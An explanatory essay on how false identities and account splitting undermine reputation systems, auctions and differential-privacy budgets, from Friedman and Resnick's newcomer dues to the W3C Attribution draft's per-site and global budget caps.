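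Some auctions spread through social networks and rely on buyers to invite their neighbours, which makes false names harder to exclude. Buyers can earn a reward for these invitations. *Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) gives an example in which an honest buyer earns nothing, but can earn 0.8 by inventing a neighbour who bids 0.9. The invented bid raises a real buyer's payment from 0.1 to 0.9. The paper describes auctions that prevent this, and a variant that gives up this protection for stronger incentives to invite people.

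### Why newcomers pay dues

An online marketplace can't always make cheating unprofitable through its prices, so it may rely on reputation. People behave well because others can look up what they did before. But if a new name is free, a cheat can drop a bad reputation and return as a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse this with a repeated game. In each round, players are paired at random and choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After every round, a fraction α of the players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name but not who is behind it.

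With permanent names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. This threat keeps everyone honest, so players can trust newcomers at once. When new names are free, a cheat returns under a different one. The players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large group somebody will soon cheat by mistake or to cause trouble, and cooperation would collapse.

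Friedman and Resnick's answer is that newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes cheats. Cheating then changing names gains 1 point now, but the player has to start again as a newcomer. With probability 1 − α, the player is still in the game next round. If dues are collected with probability *q*, meeting an established player as a newcomer then costs 2 points, because the player gets −1 instead of 1. Meeting another newcomer costs 1 point, because the player misses the chance to collect dues. In a large group where mistakes are rare, changing names stops being worthwhile when

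(1 − α) × *q* × (2(1 − α) + α) ≥ 1

If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, *q* has to be at least 0.58, so newcomers can expect bad treatment more than half the time. The community loses about 5 percent of the value of full cooperation, or about 11 percent if a fifth of the players are replaced. Honest newcomers recover only some of their dues by collecting from later newcomers, because the victim of each act of cheating loses more than the cheat gains.

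Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large group with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than imposing dues on newcomers. Any stable arrangement has to make an established name worth more than a new one, or people would keep cheating and starting again. The least wasteful way to create that difference is a transfer from newcomers to established players, because somebody gets the benefit. The exact losses depend on the simple game used in the proof, but the need for a difference seems hard to avoid wherever new names are free. On eBay, new sellers may have to accept lower prices, and when people trade Magic cards, the newcomer has to send their card first. The smaller allowance that Anthropic may give a new organisation is also a mild form of dues.

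### Entry fees and one name per person

A community could instead charge an entry fee and trust newcomers who pay it. This works well if everyone minds the fee equally, but Friedman and Resnick consider a group in which a rich player minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor player does. If a poor player values a dollar as much as a point, and a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee would have to be about $111 to stop a rich player from gaining a point by cheating and then paying to re-enter under a new identity. Poor players would stay away, because they expect to earn only 10 points over their whole time in the game. A fee low enough for them would hardly deter rich players.

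Friedman and Resnick prefer what they call once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for them in each community. Nobody has to use one, but other members will distrust anybody who doesn't. Newcomers with a certified pseudonym can be trusted immediately, because they can't get a second one after cheating.

With a blind signature, the intermediary can certify a pseudonym without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick compare this to putting a letter with the chosen pseudonym in an envelope with carbon paper. The intermediary checks the sender's identity and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The intermediary might still guess the link if a new pseudonym appears straight after a request, but users can make this harder by waiting a random time before using theirs.

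This requires an authority that can recognise each person, as Douceur's result would suggest, and people can still borrow or buy someone else's identity. Treating all online auctions as one community, with one pseudonym per seller, would make cheats easier to avoid than using a separate pseudonym for each site, but it would also let customers see that the same seller offers both children's toys and sex toys.

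### Privacy budgets

Splitting can also defeat a limit on what people learn from personal data. Suppose a hospital lets analysts ask how many of its patients have a certain disease. If the answer changes from 100 to 101 on the day Ann is admitted, anyone who knows that date learns her diagnosis. The hospital can hide her diagnosis by adding random noise to each answer.

Differential privacy measures how well the noise hides one person. Let *X* and *X*′ be two datasets that differ by one person's record. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release*, set out, a method *M* of answering is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible answers *S*,

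Pr[*M*(*X*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*X*′) ∈ *S*]

Ann's record can therefore make any answer at most e^ε times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so someone who thought Ann had a 50 percent chance of having the disease can become at most 73 percent sure. A smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise. For a count, the typical error under a standard method is about 1.4/ε. A privacy budget is a cap on the total ε that one analyst, or all analysts together, may use.

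Suppose that ten analysts each have a budget of 1 and get separately randomised answers. The probability of a particular set of ten answers is the product of the ten individual probabilities. Ann's record can change each of these by a factor of e, so it can change the product by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Under this rule, called composition, the combined loss from *k* analysts can reach *k* even though each keeps to a budget of 1, and one analyst with *k* accounts can cause the same loss.

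The full loss of ten occurs only when all ten answers point the same way, which in this example has a probability of about one in a thousand. If the hospital allows a small probability that the guarantee fails, it can often state a lower figure. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) examines AI services that look up documents to answer questions and give each account its own privacy budget. With a common type of noise, the combined loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of accounts. If each account has a budget of 1, ten accounts reach about 3.2 and fifty about 7.1, which is much less than ten and fifty but still more than the 1 that the service promised.

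### One budget for the dataset

The hospital can avoid this by giving the dataset a single privacy budget of 1 and subtracting the privacy loss of each answer from it, whoever asks. The individual losses then add up to at most 1, so the combined loss can't exceed 1.

But each answer leaves less of the privacy budget for everyone else. The table shows the result if every analyst asks one separate question and the hospital divides the budget equally.

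| Analysts | Combined loss, budget of 1 each | Combined loss, one budget of 1 | Typical error with one shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 1 | up to 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | up to 10 | up to 1 | 14 |
| 100 | up to 100 | up to 1 | 141 |

An error of 141 makes a count of about 100 useless. If the hospital instead answers queries accurately in the order they arrive, the first analyst may use up the budget. Unlike a rate limit that refills every minute, the budget for a fixed dataset can't refill, because the hospital can't take back the answers it has given. The hospital could also cap each analyst's use within the total, as the database system *DProvDB* (2023) does, though someone with several accounts would again get several shares.

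Analysts who share their answers cause much less privacy loss when they have all asked the same question. If they all get the same noisy answer, they learn nothing by comparing answers. Wang and colleagues extend this to analysts with different budgets by taking the most accurate answer and adding further noise for analysts who are entitled to less accuracy. The combined loss is then only the largest individual budget, and for counts each analyst's answer can be as accurate as if nobody else had asked. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) notes that any differentially private method allows something similar if the combined loss can be a constant factor above the largest budget. Neither approach helps when the analysts ask different questions.

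### False websites and a shared budget

Web browsers may soon have to manage this trade-off for billions of devices. *Attribution Level 1*, a draft from the web standards organisation W3C, lets advertisers measure whether people who saw an ad later bought something. The browser records the ads and sends encrypted reports to a separate service, which combines them and adds noise. On each device, each shopping site has a privacy budget for each week of ads. Sites that recognise the same person can together learn more in proportion to their number. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which introduced the accounting method, includes a proof that the budgets of cooperating sites add up.

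The draft therefore also sets a global budget for each device, covering all sites. Because many honest sites share it, it has to be much larger than any one site's budget. W3C acknowledges that a budget this large can't provide meaningful privacy protection alone, and treats it as a fallback against coordinated sites.

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers who helped design the standard, shows that a site can learn more than its individual budget allows even if no sites are cooperating. One site's results can influence which ads people see, and so what other sites' data contain. A refusal caused by the shared budget can also reveal something about other sites' requests. The global budget doesn't have this problem, because it counts everything that all the sites learn.

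But an attacker can exhaust a global privacy budget. In the researchers' tests, each site has a budget of 1 and the device has a budget of 8, so eight false sites could use it all up after a single visit. Honest shops would then get empty reports. The attacker learns little from this, but can make the system useless for competitors.

Tholoniat and colleagues cap how much of the global privacy budget any one site can use, and let each user action, such as a click, activate only two or three new sites. Registering a thousand more sites then achieves little unless real people click often enough to activate them. The researchers also considered limiting the number of requests, but many legitimate requests use no budget, and a patient attacker could stay below the limit. W3C has adopted the design in its draft.

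The caps do little harm to honest advertisers if browsers set them well. In tests without an attack, using data from the advertising company Criteo, the typical error was 5.2 percent with or without suitable caps. When the researchers set one cap too low, the error rose to 14 percent. However, an attacker with a popular website can still collect many real clicks. Tholoniat and colleagues suggest that browsers could also require sites to register with a trusted authority. This would make false sites more expensive, but it would also make it harder for small shops to find out whether their ads work.
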